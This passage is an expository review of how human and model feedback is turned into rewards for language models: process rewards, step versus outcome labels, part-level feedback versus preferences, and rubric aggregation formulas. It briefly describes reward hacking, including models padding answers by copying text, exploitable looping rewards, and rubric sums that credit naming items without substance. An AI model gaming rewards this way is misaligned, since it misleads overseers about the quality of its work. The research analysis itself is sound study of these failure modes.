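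Even where outcome labels are too weak, people may not have to label every step. Emadi shows that a label partway through lets a learner judge the steps just before it without waiting for the outcome. If all steps weaken the signal equally, spacing the labels evenly makes the hardest step as easy to judge as possible. If a project's outcome labels are informative for about 30 steps back, people could then check roughly every thirtieth step.

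Jia and colleagues also prove that the advantage of a step can serve as an ideal step reward. The advantage is how much the step raises the expected final reward compared with what the model would usually do at that point. Researchers can estimate it from sampled continuations, the same method that produced poor correctness labels for Zhang and colleagues. Sampled continuations can therefore be a sensible basis for reinforcement learning towards right answers and still be a bad way to identify wrong steps.

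### Why DeepSeek trained without step rewards

DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1, a reasoning model trained largely with outcome rewards, gives three reasons for not using a PRM in that training. First, steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to decide whether a step is correct, since labels from models may not be good enough and people can't label at the necessary scale. Third, a learned reward model is prone to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra computing power and complicates training. DeepSeek acknowledges that a PRM can help choose among finished answers or guide a search, but found its benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning too small to justify the extra computation.

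The study by Zheng and colleagues supports the first two reasons. Some models split their solutions into many tiny steps while others wrote long paragraphs, so the researchers had a language model divide all the solutions again before the experts saw them. The experts often disagreed even though they had reference solutions.

### Learning to judge steps from outcomes

DeepSeek's reasons apply to step labels and step rewards, but a model can also learn to judge steps without either. Fan and colleagues had a small language model read a solution, write out its reasoning, label each step and then judge whether the final answer was right. The reward was 1 if its judgment of the final answer was correct and 0 otherwise, regardless of its step labels. Training on 3,200 solutions raised the model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2.

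Rewarding the verdict improved the step labels because checking the steps is a good way to reach the right verdict. Fan and colleagues express this as a lower limit on what the model's written thoughts must reveal about the steps:

information about the steps ≥ U − E − L

U is the uncertainty about the outcome before the model starts to think. E is the uncertainty that corresponds to the verdict's error rate, and L is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the correctness of every step is known. Suppose the outcome is initially a coin toss, so U is 1 bit, and the verdict is wrong 10% of the time, so E is 0.47 bits. If the steps determine the outcome, L is 0 and the thoughts must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. If L is 0.5 bits, this minimum falls to 0.03 bits, so the verdicts could be just as accurate with almost no checking of steps.

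The experiments fit this account. Training improved the model's ProcessBench score by 13.9 points when it thought before giving labels, but by only 0.7 points when it did not. Another model's verdicts kept improving while its step labels got worse, apparently because it had learned to predict failure without finding the cause.

The gains were smaller for agents that use tools, where the models' accuracy at finding the first error rose by an average of 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Fan and colleagues explain that an agent often fails because it left out an action or gathered too little evidence, so no visible step is clearly wrong. Omissions are also hard for people to label.

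The models differed, and the small model scored above the reward model trained on PRM800K even before any training, so these results don't show that outcome labels are better than human step labels. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made a closer comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* by training the same kind of reward model on human step labels, on outcome labels and on both.

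The reward model estimates two probabilities at each step: that the step breaks sound reasoning, and that it repairs unsound reasoning. If the reasoning so far has a 90% chance of being sound, and the next step has a 10% chance of breaking it and a 50% chance of repairing it, the new chance is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86%. The estimate after the last step depends on all the earlier estimates, so an outcome label can correct those too. Unlike a model that only detects the first mistake, it can give credit for fixing one.

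| Training labels | Choosing among finished answers | Guiding a search | ProcessBench | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human step labels | 72.0 | 59.7 | 58.3 | 59.8 |
| Outcome labels | 74.2 | 69.5 | 56.2 | 61.6 |
| Both | 74.4 | 72.2 | 65.8 | 65.4 |

Gan and colleagues found that adding human step labels to outcome labels made almost no difference in choosing among finished answers, but raised the score for finding mistakes by 9.6 points. In reinforcement learning, only a reward model trained on both kinds of label was worth using, given that a simple answer check with no reward model scored 63.0. They used only a fifth of PRM800K, so projects where final answers are easy to check may need far fewer human step labels than OpenAI collected.

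## Part-level feedback versus overall preferences in training language models

When a request has no answer key, the realistic alternative to rating parts of an output is to have people choose between whole outputs. A few research groups have collected both kinds of human feedback on the same task and trained models on each. Two of these experiments favoured part-level feedback and one found no advantage, but all of them also changed something besides the size of the piece that people judged.

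### Marking errors by type

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, came closest to a direct test. Their task was to answer factual questions, such as when the Rams moved to St. Louis, in a few sentences based on Wikipedia passages. They trained a small language model on 1,000 human-written answers, then had it answer several thousand more questions. Fifteen crowdworkers, picked from about 70 candidates, marked three kinds of error in its answers:

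- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, which workers highlighted as narrowly as possible
- facts that contradicted the passages or didn't appear in them, which workers also highlighted
- missing information, which workers recorded for the answer as a whole by pointing to the passage sentences it should have used.

Workers didn't check the facts in text they had already marked as irrelevant, so no phrase received two marks. They also rewrote each answer to fix its errors.

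For the overall preferences, the same group of workers compared four answers to each question, which makes six pairs. They were asked to consider every error they could find, but not to mark any. Comparing four answers took about six minutes per question, as did examining one answer closely in the other task, so the two kinds of feedback required roughly the same human time.

Two workers marked each of 300 answers. They rarely highlighted exactly the same words, but they agreed 83% of the time on whether a clause was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error, and 85% of the time on whether an answer was complete. In the training data, about half the clauses were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and 75% of answers were incomplete. If the 300 answers had similar rates, kappa was about 0.66 for the clause judgments and 0.60 for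 completeness.

Wu and colleagues report that workers agreed less about overall preferences than about part-level feedback. The length of the text being judged may have little to do with this, because workers agreed almost as well on completeness, which is a judgment of the whole answer, as they did on single clauses. Asking a specific question may matter more than asking about a small piece of text.

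### Adding three rewards together

The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. One gave every clause +1 or −1, another did the same for every sentence, and the third gave the whole answer a completeness score. Leaving out the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the reward in reinforcement learning was

reward = 0.3 × (good clauses − bad clauses) + 0.5 × (accurate sentences − inaccurate sentences) + 0.3 × completeness

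The algorithm received the points for each clause or sentence where that piece ended, so it could tell which text had earned them.

This sum can favour longer answers. An accurate sentence with two clauses adds 1.1 points if both clauses are relevant and 0.5 if only one is, and it subtracts 0.1 if neither is. Yet the trained model's answers were only about 5% longer than the starting model's. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, answers were 85% longer, because the model copied large amounts of text from the passages. The relevance reward limited length even though its reward model classified only 70% of clauses correctly.

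Someone also has to choose how much weight each reward gets. The researchers fixed the factual weight at 0.5 and searched for values of the other two that let all three rewards rise during training. Lowering the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 made answers 46% longer and also more complete and factual, but less relevant. The workers' marks aren't enough to determine which of these answers is best, whereas workers who choose between whole answers weigh the trade-off themselves.

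### Results against preference training

Workers then compared answers from the two trained models on 200 test questions.

| Workers judged | Part-level model better | Tie | Preference model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 19.5% | 71.0% | 9.5% |
| Overall quality | 30.5% | 45.0% | 24.5% |

The part-level model also made fewer factual errors and produced less irrelevant or repetitive text. Preference training reduced factual errors too, but it made answers less relevant than the starting model's, perhaps because people tend to prefer longer answers when judging them as a whole.

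The model trained on part-level feedback beat the preference model 39 to 19 on completeness. If the models were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. It also won 61 to 49 on overall quality, but chance would produce a gap at least that large almost 30% of the time. This is good evidence that part-level training improved the qualities it targeted, but weak evidence that it produced better answers overall. Still, the preference model didn't win on overall quality, even though that was the only thing it was trained to improve.

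### Differences besides granularity

Wu and colleagues used the workers' rewritten answers to build training pairs for the completeness reward model, but not for the preference reward model. A program compared the passage sentences each sampled answer drew on with those the rewritten answer drew on, and treated the closer match as more complete. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the workers' rewriting rather than from their marks.

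The completeness model identified the better of two answers 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the preference model. The researchers see this gap as a sign that overall judgments are more ambiguous, but it could also arise because a program labeled the completeness pairs, applying the same rule to each one. Such labels are easier to learn than people's choices, whether or not they are more accurate.

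The evaluation may also have favoured the part-level model. The workers who judged the final answers came from the group that had marked the training data, and they used the same definitions of error, so a model trained on those definitions should score well. The part-level method also combined three reward models with weights chosen by search, while the preference method used a single reward model.

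The researchers could have separated some of these explanations by training one more model, an ordinary reward model that predicts the total of each worker's marks. If it had done as well as the three separate models, the benefit would have come from more accurate labels. If it had done worse, knowing where the errors were would have mattered.

The same paper contains an experiment on toxic text that does isolate the value of locating feedback within the text. Wu and colleagues scored toxicity from 0 to 1 with Perspective, an existing program trained on human ratings. One model received a reward based on the toxicity of its finished output. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the resulting drop in toxicity. Suppose the score starts at 0 and is 0.1 after the first sentence, 0.7 after the second and 0.6 after the third. The sentence rewards are then −0.1, −0.6 and +0.1,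 which add up to −0.6, the negative of the final toxicity score.

Both methods therefore rank finished outputs identically, and neither has an advantage in accuracy or length. But the sentence rewards identify the second sentence as the cause of the problem. The researchers sampled four outputs per prompt and recorded the toxicity score of the most toxic one. This score averaged 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training on whole-output rewards and 0.081 after training on sentence rewards. The training settings differed slightly because the team tuned each method separately, but the results are good evidence that rewards that locate an error help reinforcement learning even when the total score is the same. The experiment did not test whether people rate sentences more accurately than whole texts, because one program supplied all the scores.

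### Highlighted passages and rewrites

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, a later study with human labels, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had four annotators read pairs of long responses about a document. The annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list and then chose the better response. This took 455 seconds per pair, only 9% more than the 419 seconds for the choice alone, because an annotator has to read both responses carefully anyway.

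Annotators agreed moderately on the choices, with a kappa of 0.47, but hardly at all on the exact passages and reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this isn't real disagreement, since annotators didn't have to mark every flaw and might have endorsed each other's marks. That is reasonable, but unmarked flaws would be a serious problem for a summed score, which would treat them as acceptable text.

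The language model that had written the responses revised them, fixing one disliked passage at a time. The researchers then trained that model directly to prefer the revised versions, without adding up the marks or training a reward model. Four people compared the trained models' responses to 40 new prompts, and the researchers converted the results into Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a larger gap means the higher-rated side is more likely to win.

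| What the model learned to prefer | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| No training (original model) | 1383 |
| The better of two responses | 1465 |
| A response with the first disliked passage fixed | 1525 |
| A response with all disliked passages fixed | 1612 |
| Each revision over the version before it | 1634 |

The step-by-step method's 169-point lead over ordinary choices means it would win about 73% of comparisons. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 247 points.

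Much of the gain probably comes from the rewriting. A choice between two responses can only teach the model to prefer the better one, even if both are poor, while a revision can be better than either. Training on the separate revisions was not significantly better than training on the finished rewrite, so breaking the improvement into steps added little. An annotator's general comment on the whole response might have been enough for a good rewrite, but the researchers didn't test this. The revision methods started from a model fine-tuned on the finished rewrites, but that is unlikely to explain the result, because the fine-tuning alone left the rating almost unchanged, at 1377.

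### One judgment for each rule

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) divided the rating task by criterion instead of by passage. They built Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, and wrote 23 rules for it, such as not offering financial advice and not making threats. Raters tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule and then judged whether it had.

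To see whether specific rules helped, the researchers collected 1,078 conversations and had two raters judge each one against every harm rule and against a general rule forbidding harmful statements. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.53 on whether the chatbot had broken any specific rule and 0.37 on whether it had broken the general one. The researchers combined the part-level judgments by checking whether any rule was broken, so one violation counted in full no matter how many rules the chatbot had followed.

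The specific rules had higher agreement but did not cover every harm. When raters tried to make the chatbot break the general rule, at least 19 of 566 conversations revealed harms outside those rules.

Glaese and colleagues also trained two classifiers on the same rule-by-rule labels. One estimated the chance that each rule had been broken and took the highest estimate. The other predicted directly whether any rule had been broken. Given one conversation with a violation and one without, the rule-by-rule classifier ranked them correctly 85% of the time and the general classifier 77%. The classifiers' design might explain this gap, since one answered in words and the other used a single added output layer. Both learned from the same human judgments, so differences in human error can't explain it. The researchers didn't train a classifier on the raters' general judgments of harm, which would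 have tested part-level against holistic feedback more closely.

The chatbot Sparrow learned from both preferences and rule judgments. Its reward was a preference score plus the average of its rule scores, with the two rescaled to similar ranges. Training on preferences alone made people like Sparrow's responses more but also made it break more rules. Many of the people who supplied preferences had never done the rule task, and the researchers suspect that some chose rule-breaking responses without noticing.

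Averaging over 23 rules gives a single violation little effect on the score. If the estimated chance that Sparrow followed one rule falls from 99% to 5% while the others stay at 99%, the average falls by only 4%. When choosing among finished responses, the team multiplied the preference score by the geometric mean of the rule scores, so the same violation reduces the result by 12%.

### Five attributes or one helpfulness rating

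Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) found weaker evidence for part-level feedback in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which compared reward models trained on different kinds of rating for the same prompts and responses. Raters scored each response on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then chose the better of two responses and indicated how much better it was. The researchers trained all the reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and measured how often each scored the better response higher on the RewardBench benchmark.

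| Training labels | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| All five attributes | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Choices, ignoring how strong they were | 91.5 |
| Choices, giving strong ones more weight | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness, then choices weighted by strength | 93.7 |

Helpfulness is close to an overall rating, so the other four attributes added nothing to the reward model's overall accuracy. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice between ratings and preferences matters little if training uses all the information in the labels, including how strong each preference is. The five attributes don't show where an error is, so they lack the advantage that sentence rewards had in the toxicity experiment.

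Raters in this study had already scored both responses on all five attributes when they chose between them, so their overall judgments were not purely holistic. Their choices correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. Thinking about correctness and coherence first may have improved both the choices and the helpfulness scores, so a project that collected only quick choices might get worse results.

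The choices also contained information that the scores did not. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one 45.5% of the time. This probably explains why training on helpfulness and then on choices worked better than training on either alone. The researchers also filtered the choices heavily, keeping the three most similar judgments of each pair and discarding pairs with wide disagreement or no clear winner. This raised kappa from 0.49 to 0.88, so the benchmark scores don't show how well a reward model would learn from one person's unfiltered choice.

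### The sum hidden in preference learning

A method that collects only holistic choices can still rely on a sum. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by showing people two video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asking which behaviour was better. Reinforcement learning needed a reward for every moment, but people had judged only whole clips. The researchers connected the two with this formula:

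probability that the person prefers clip 1 = e^(R_1) / (e^(R_1) + e^(R_2))

R_1 is the sum of the rewards that the model assigns to the steps of clip 1, and R_2 is the same sum for clip 2. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a sum in place of each score. The person judges whole clips, and training fits step rewards whose totals would explain the person's choice.

The formula assumes that only the total matters, so a good moment counts the same at the start as at the end, even though people give extra weight to endings. Christiano and colleagues note that they could have modelled the effect of timing. They allowed for carelessness by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time.

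### Judging by regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, object that people also consider where a clip begins and ends. They propose that people choose the clip with less regret, which measures how far the behaviour fell short of the best possible. Let the value of a situation be the highest total reward still obtainable from it. When actions have predictable results,

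regret = value at the start − (rewards during the clip + value at the end)

Suppose a robot is five steps from its goal, loses one point per step, and finishes the task when it arrives. In clip A the robot takes two steps towards the goal, and in clip B it takes two steps away.

| | Value at the start | Rewards during the clip | Value at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A | −5 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
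| Clip B | −5 | −2 | −7 | 4 |

Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the summed model predicts that people will choose each one half the time. The regret model predicts that they will choose clip A 98% of the time, which seems much more realistic.

Now suppose people do choose clip A 98% of the time and a program has to infer the rewards. If it uses the regret model and assumes that every step has the same reward, it correctly infers a reward of −1 per step. If it uses the summed model, equal rewards can't explain the choices. Clip A's total must be four points higher, so the program has to infer that a step towards the goal is worth two points more than a step away.

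Many pairs of rewards satisfy that condition. The program could give 0 points for a step forward and −2 for a step back, so the robot would do best by going straight to the goal. It could also give +1.5 and −0.5. A step forward and a step back would together earn one point, so the robot could collect points forever by moving back and forth without arriving. People's choices between clips of equal length can't rule out the second pair, because adding the same amount to every step doesn't change which clip has the higher total. Similarly, a generous rating scale rewards extra lines when their ratings are summed.

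To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught 50 people the rules of a game in which a van makes deliveries on a grid, then collected 1,812 choices between short clips. The regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the choice a person made, compared with 54% for the summed model and 50% for guessing. The regret model therefore describes people's choices better, but neither model predicts them well. Rewards inferred with the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often when there were few choices to learn from, though both models succeeded with larger datasets.

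The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour. This is plausible when they can see a van and its destination on a map, but less so when they are judging an answer on an unfamiliar subject.

Regret also suggests a better way to rate steps. A rater could compare each step with the best available next step, giving 0 if it is equally good and a negative score if it is worse. Adding these scores makes sense because their sum is the negative of the whole sequence's regret. Extra steps can't raise the total, since no step scores above 0. But a rater who scores every step too harshly would still penalise longer outputs, and the rater has to know what the best next step was.

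### Why chatbots mostly avoid the problem

Methods that assume a sum often succeed, which is surprising if people judge by regret. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. When people judge by regret, a program that assumes a sum learns how far each step falls short of the best one, such as the 0 and −2 in the robot example. Using these numbers as rewards still leads to the best behaviour, as long as the best action in every situation scores exactly 0.

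Learned scores are rarely that exact. In 1,080 simulated training runs, the researchers compared using the scores as rewards with choosing the highest-scoring action each time. The results differed in 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which method would do better from whether the task should end and whether the program could earn points by going in a circle.

The usual way of training chatbots avoids most of the problems with summing step-level ratings, as Knox and colleagues point out, because the "clip" being judged is a single response and the sum has only one term. Training a reward model on choices between whole responses therefore requires no assumption about how the value of a response depends on its sentences.

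Researchers make the same assumption when they use choices between whole responses to infer rewards for smaller pieces. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) reviews several such methods and proposes one that scores sentences. One earlier method scores a response by adding up its token rewards, so extra tokens can raise the score. Another divides a score for the whole response among the tokens using the reward model's attention weights, which indicate how much the model drew on each token. If the shares add up to the original score, extra tokens only split the same reward into smaller shares. Either method can give reinforcement learning more precise feedback without anyone rating the parts, but the reward for each part is the model's estimate, not a human judgment.

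## Sum, product, minimum or overall verdict

The choice of formula can change which output scores highest, even when the ratings of the parts stay the same. A project can also skip the formula and have a judge who knows the criteria give one overall score.

### Four formulas for one set of ratings

Suppose raters give a score of 1 to each sound step and 0 to each wrong one. Solution A has ten sound steps, solution B has nine sound steps and a fatal error, and solution C solves the problem in five sound steps.

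| | Sum | Mean | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ten sound steps | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B: nine sound steps, one fatal error | 9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| C: five sound steps | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

B reaches a wrong answer, yet its sum is 90% of A's and almost twice C's. C's mean is only slightly higher than B's. B's product and minimum are both zero.

The sum makes sense when each part is still valuable if another part fails. For example, a list of ten museums is still useful if one has closed. The mean also lets good parts make up for a bad one, but it gives a short output the same score as a long one with the same share of good parts. The product and the minimum suit outputs that fail if any part fails, such as a calculation or a proof.

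With right-or-wrong labels, the product and the minimum always agree. They can disagree when the ratings are probabilities. Suppose one solution has ten steps, each with a 95% chance of being correct, and another has nine steps at 99% and one at 70%. The first has the higher minimum (0.95 against 0.70), but the second has a slightly higher product (0.64 against 0.60), because the product compounds the 5% chance of error at each of the first solution's ten steps.

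If each rating is the chance that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are, the product is the chance that the whole solution is correct. The minimum is the upper limit on that chance. For the solution with ten steps at 95%, the chance is 60% if errors in different steps are independent. It is 95% if they all come from the same risk, such as having misread the problem, and 50% if the solution never contains more than one mistake.

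Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of penalties. A step with a 99% chance of being correct adds −0.01 to the total, and a step with a 10% chance adds −2.3. No step can add a positive amount, so padding can lower the score but can't raise it. Ten steps at 98% give a product of 0.82, while twenty give 0.67. Lightman and colleagues note that their product rule has a slight bias against solutions with more steps. Longer solutions have more chances to go wrong, so the lower score is unfair only if the model underestimates the probability that sound steps are correct.

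Lightman and colleagues compared the product with the minimum, and also tried counting neutral steps as either positive or negative. The table shows the share of competition problems solved when their PRM chose among 1,860 solutions to each.

| Neutral steps counted as | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The best and worst results differ by only four problems out of 500. With so many solutions to choose from, some probably score well on every step, and both rules would place those near the top. The comparison didn't include the sum or the mean.

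Even the sum can work for best-of-N selection if all the solutions have the same number of steps and each step is labeled either right or wrong. The sum, the product and the minimum would then all choose a solution with every step right, if there is one. The sum goes wrong when lengths differ, or in reinforcement learning, where B would receive its nine points as reward.

### Small errors add up when every step must pass

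Requiring every step to pass makes the score very sensitive to raters marking sound steps as wrong. If a rater wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, independently, a flawless 20-step solution passes with probability 0.98^20, or 67%.

| False alarms per sound step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% of flawless solutions fail | 18% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 33% | 64% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 92% |

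A rater would have to reject no more than about one sound step in 390 to fail fewer than 5% of flawless 20-step solutions. A 2% false-alarm rate would barely affect a sum, lowering the average total from 20 to 19.6, but a fatal error would also lower the total by only one point.

Real raters may do better than the table suggests. In ProcessBench, the first three experts agreed on 80% of the sound solutions to the hardest problems. If the final labels were right and the experts erred independently, each expert wrongly rejected about 7% of those solutions. This estimate is optimistic because the researchers had discarded the solutions on which the experts disagreed most.

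False alarms also do less damage when they cluster in the same solutions. If a rater misreads 2% of solutions and rejects every step in them, but makes no other mistakes, a rule that requires every step to pass fails only 2% of flawless solutions. Under this rule, rejecting many steps in a solution does no more harm than rejecting one, whereas in a sum the errors add up.

### Raters who agree on the whole but not on the steps

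Several raters can label the same solution to reduce false alarms, but the result may depend on whether the project first combines labels across raters or across steps. Suppose three raters label a three-step solution, and each rejects a different step.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | wrong | right | right | reject |
| Rater 2 | right | wrong | right | reject |
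| Rater 3 | right | right | wrong | reject |
| Majority | right | right | right | reject |

Every rater thinks the solution contains a mistake, but a majority accepts each step. A project that votes on the steps and then checks whether all of them passed would therefore call the solution flawless.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this problem in courts with several judges and called it the doctrinal paradox. Suppose a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge thinks both are true, another thinks the contract was valid but not broken, and a third thinks the defendant broke the contract but it was not valid. Two judges think the contract was valid and two think it was broken, so voting on each question separately makes the defendant liable. But two of the three judges would find the defendant not liable.

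For step labels, whether to vote before or after combining the steps depends on why the raters disagree. If, for example, three raters each reject a different step and all three rejections are false alarms, voting on each step first gives the right result. If each rater has found a real mistake that the others missed, the solution has three mistakes, but every step still passes the vote.

The next table compares the two orders for a 20-step solution with a 2% false-alarm rate. Each rater catches an obvious mistake 70% of the time and a subtle one 40% of the time, and the raters err independently.

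| Method | Flawless solutions rejected | Solutions with one obvious mistake rejected | Solutions with one subtle mistake rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 33% | 80% | 59% |
| Three raters vote on each step, and every step must pass | 2% | 79% | 37% |
| Three raters each judge the whole, then vote | 26% | 89% | 64% |

Voting on each step almost eliminates wrongful rejections, because two raters would have to raise the same false alarm. But two raters also have to catch the same real mistake, so most subtle mistakes get through. Voting on the whole solution catches more flawed solutions, though partly by luck, since a rater may reject one because of a false alarm on a sound step.

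A project can avoid choosing between these methods by asking the other raters to review any step that one of them rejected, after showing them that rater's reason. People can often recognise a mistake that they would not have found themselves. Without this check, the project should at least store each rater's labels separately, because nobody can reconstruct the disagreement from the majority labels.

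The paradox doesn't arise if the project averages the labels and adds them up. Each rater's total in the three-step example is 2, and the averaged labels (two-thirds for each step) also add up to 2. With the product and the minimum, it matters whether the project averages across raters before or after combining the steps. The averaged labels have a product of 0.30 and a minimum of 0.67, but both rules give 0 when applied to each rater separately.

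DeepMind's first-mistake labels also avoid the paradox. Every step after the first mistake counts as incorrect, so rater 1 rejects all three steps, rater 2 rejects steps 2 and 3, and rater 3 rejects only step 3. A majority accepts step 1 and rejects the other two, so the solution fails, which matches every rater's own verdict. The pooled location of the first mistake is less trustworthy than the verdict, because it is step 2, which only one rater chose.

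### Adding up criteria or giving one score

In most recent experiments on combining ratings, language models judge answers using rubrics. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write criteria for about 40,000 medical and science questions, based on reference answers. Each criterion was essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall to avoid (0.8). A judging model checked whether an answer met each criterion, and the summed score was the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight.

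One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severely acidic blood in the first four hours. The reference answer is about 150 milliequivalents, with a warning against correcting the whole imbalance at once. An answer of 600 that meets every other criterion would lose only the weight for the right dose and score 4.2 out of 5.2, or 81%. A short answer that gives the right dose and the reason for caution, but no calculation, scores 48%.

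Under the instructions for writing the rubrics, an answer is invalid if it lacks anything essential, but the scoring formula deducts only 19% for the dangerous dose. Failing every answer that misses an essential criterion would not fix the ranking, because this rubric also lists the dose formula as essential, so the short answer would fail too. Someone giving an overall score could see that the dose matters most.

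Gunjal and colleagues tested this alternative by showing the judging model the full rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each kind of reward and tested it on 1,000 health conversations from HealthBench, which has physician-written criteria, and on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Reward | Model that wrote the rubrics | HealthBench | GPQA |
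|---|---|---|---|
| Summed criteria | o3-mini | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| One overall score, with the rubric | o3-mini | 31.1% | 38.6% |
| Summed criteria | GPT-4o | 29.8% | 30.3% |
| One overall score, with the rubric | GPT-4o | 31.9% | 36.6% |

The overall score did better in all four comparisons, even on HealthBench, which calculates its scores by adding up criteria. Training on an overall score given without a rubric led to only 24.9% on HealthBench and 34.1% on GPQA, so seeing the rubric mattered too. The size of the advantage is uncertain. On HealthBench it was 5.5 points with one set of rubrics and 2.1 with the other, and the GPQA results varied by several points between test runs. The judging task also changed from a series of yes-or-no decisions to one graded score, so the formula may not explain the whole difference.

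*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) repeated the comparison on medical questions, keeping the wording of the criteria fixed. It added a compromise that sorts related criteria into a few groups and gives a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. The table gives averages over three training runs. The physician-consensus criteria, which the researchers kept out of training, assess whether the answer makes the right decision for that user, such as stating clearly that someone needs emergency care.

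| Reward | HealthBench's detailed criteria | Physician-consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| All criteria in a group must hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |

The overall score was again better than the sum, and changing the weights didn't help. All four rewards left the model below its untrained score of 54.1 on the physician-consensus criteria, so the overall score only made the drop smaller. It also helped much less on science questions, where it recovered at most 3.2 points.

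The researchers also edited answers to 300 clinical cases and measured, before any training, how the edits changed the rewards. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the summed score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Grouping the criteria removed the gain from naming an item, but deleting the most important recommendation still lowered the score by only 0.8 points. Grouping can stop easy criteria from earning points by themselves, but it doesn't necessarily give the most important criterion more weight.

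Strict rules can also leave too little to learn from. When the researchers merged all the criteria into a single group that had to hold as a whole, all the answers sampled for a question received the same reward about two-thirds of the time, so the reward couldn't show which answers were better.

These results are better evidence about which formulas are risky than about how people should judge. An answer with the wrong dose would score 81% whether a person or a model had checked the criteria. But the success of the overall score may not carry over to people. A model can read the whole rubric for every answer, whereas people get tired and weigh the criteria differently from case to case. In the hiring studies, formulas usually did better than experts who had the same information. To test this, an experiment would need to give people the same rubric and compare the sum of their verdicts with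 their overall scores.

### Why different weights change so little

Choosing better weights made almost no difference in *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026), though it is an obvious remedy when the sum gives a fatal error too small a penalty. The study kept the criteria and the judging model's verdicts the same and changed only the method of combining them. The table shows how often each method picked the response that people preferred.

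| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash as judge | Llama 3.1 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of all criteria | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| Averages within groups, then across groups | 72.6% | 71.3% |
| Weighted average with adjusted weights | 72.2% | 73.3% |
| Groups with adjusted weights | 72.5% | 71.3% |

Qian and colleagues conclude that the quality of the criteria matters more than how a project combines them. But all four methods they tested are weighted averages, which let good parts make up for bad ones. The experiment didn't include a product, a minimum or an overall verdict. Its result is therefore compatible with the medical one, where new weights didn't help but replacing the sum did. The earlier finding that equally weighted formulas predict students' grades well also suggests that the exact weights matter little. When most criteria favour the same output, almost any sensible weights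 will favour it too.

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that criteria with equal weights can have unequal influence. A criterion's influence is its weight times its gain, which is the difference between the average score of outputs that meet it and the average score of those that don't. Suppose a person gives clear answers a 6 and unclear ones a 2, but gives accurate answers a 5 and inaccurate ones a 4. Adding the two ratings weights them equally, but clarity counts four times as much as accuracy because its gain is 4 and accuracy's is 1.

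Rescaling the ratings to equalise the gains made the rankings worse. When Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale one judging model's scores, the share of answer sets it ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. A small gain often means that the judge can hardly tell whether an output meets the criterion, so stretching those scores also magnifies their noise. Limiting extreme scores instead raised the share to 77.2%.

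Turning the scores into yes-or-no verdicts lowered the share far more, to 31.4%, mainly because so many answers then tied. A project that collects graded ratings from people should therefore be careful about rounding them before adding them up. But the study can't show whether a sum is the right formula, because it defined the better answer as the one that met more criteria. For the same reason, it provides only weak evidence against using official importance weights, which often failed to improve the rankings.

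### Criteria that depend on one another

Sometimes a criterion deserves credit only if another one holds. Citing evidence for a claim is worth little if the claim is false, but a plain sum awards points for the citation anyway. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, compared two ways of taking such dependencies into account. Hard gating removes all credit for a criterion if its prerequisite fails. Soft gating reduces the credit according to how doubtful the prerequisite is:

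adjusted rating = rating × (q + (1 − q) × r)

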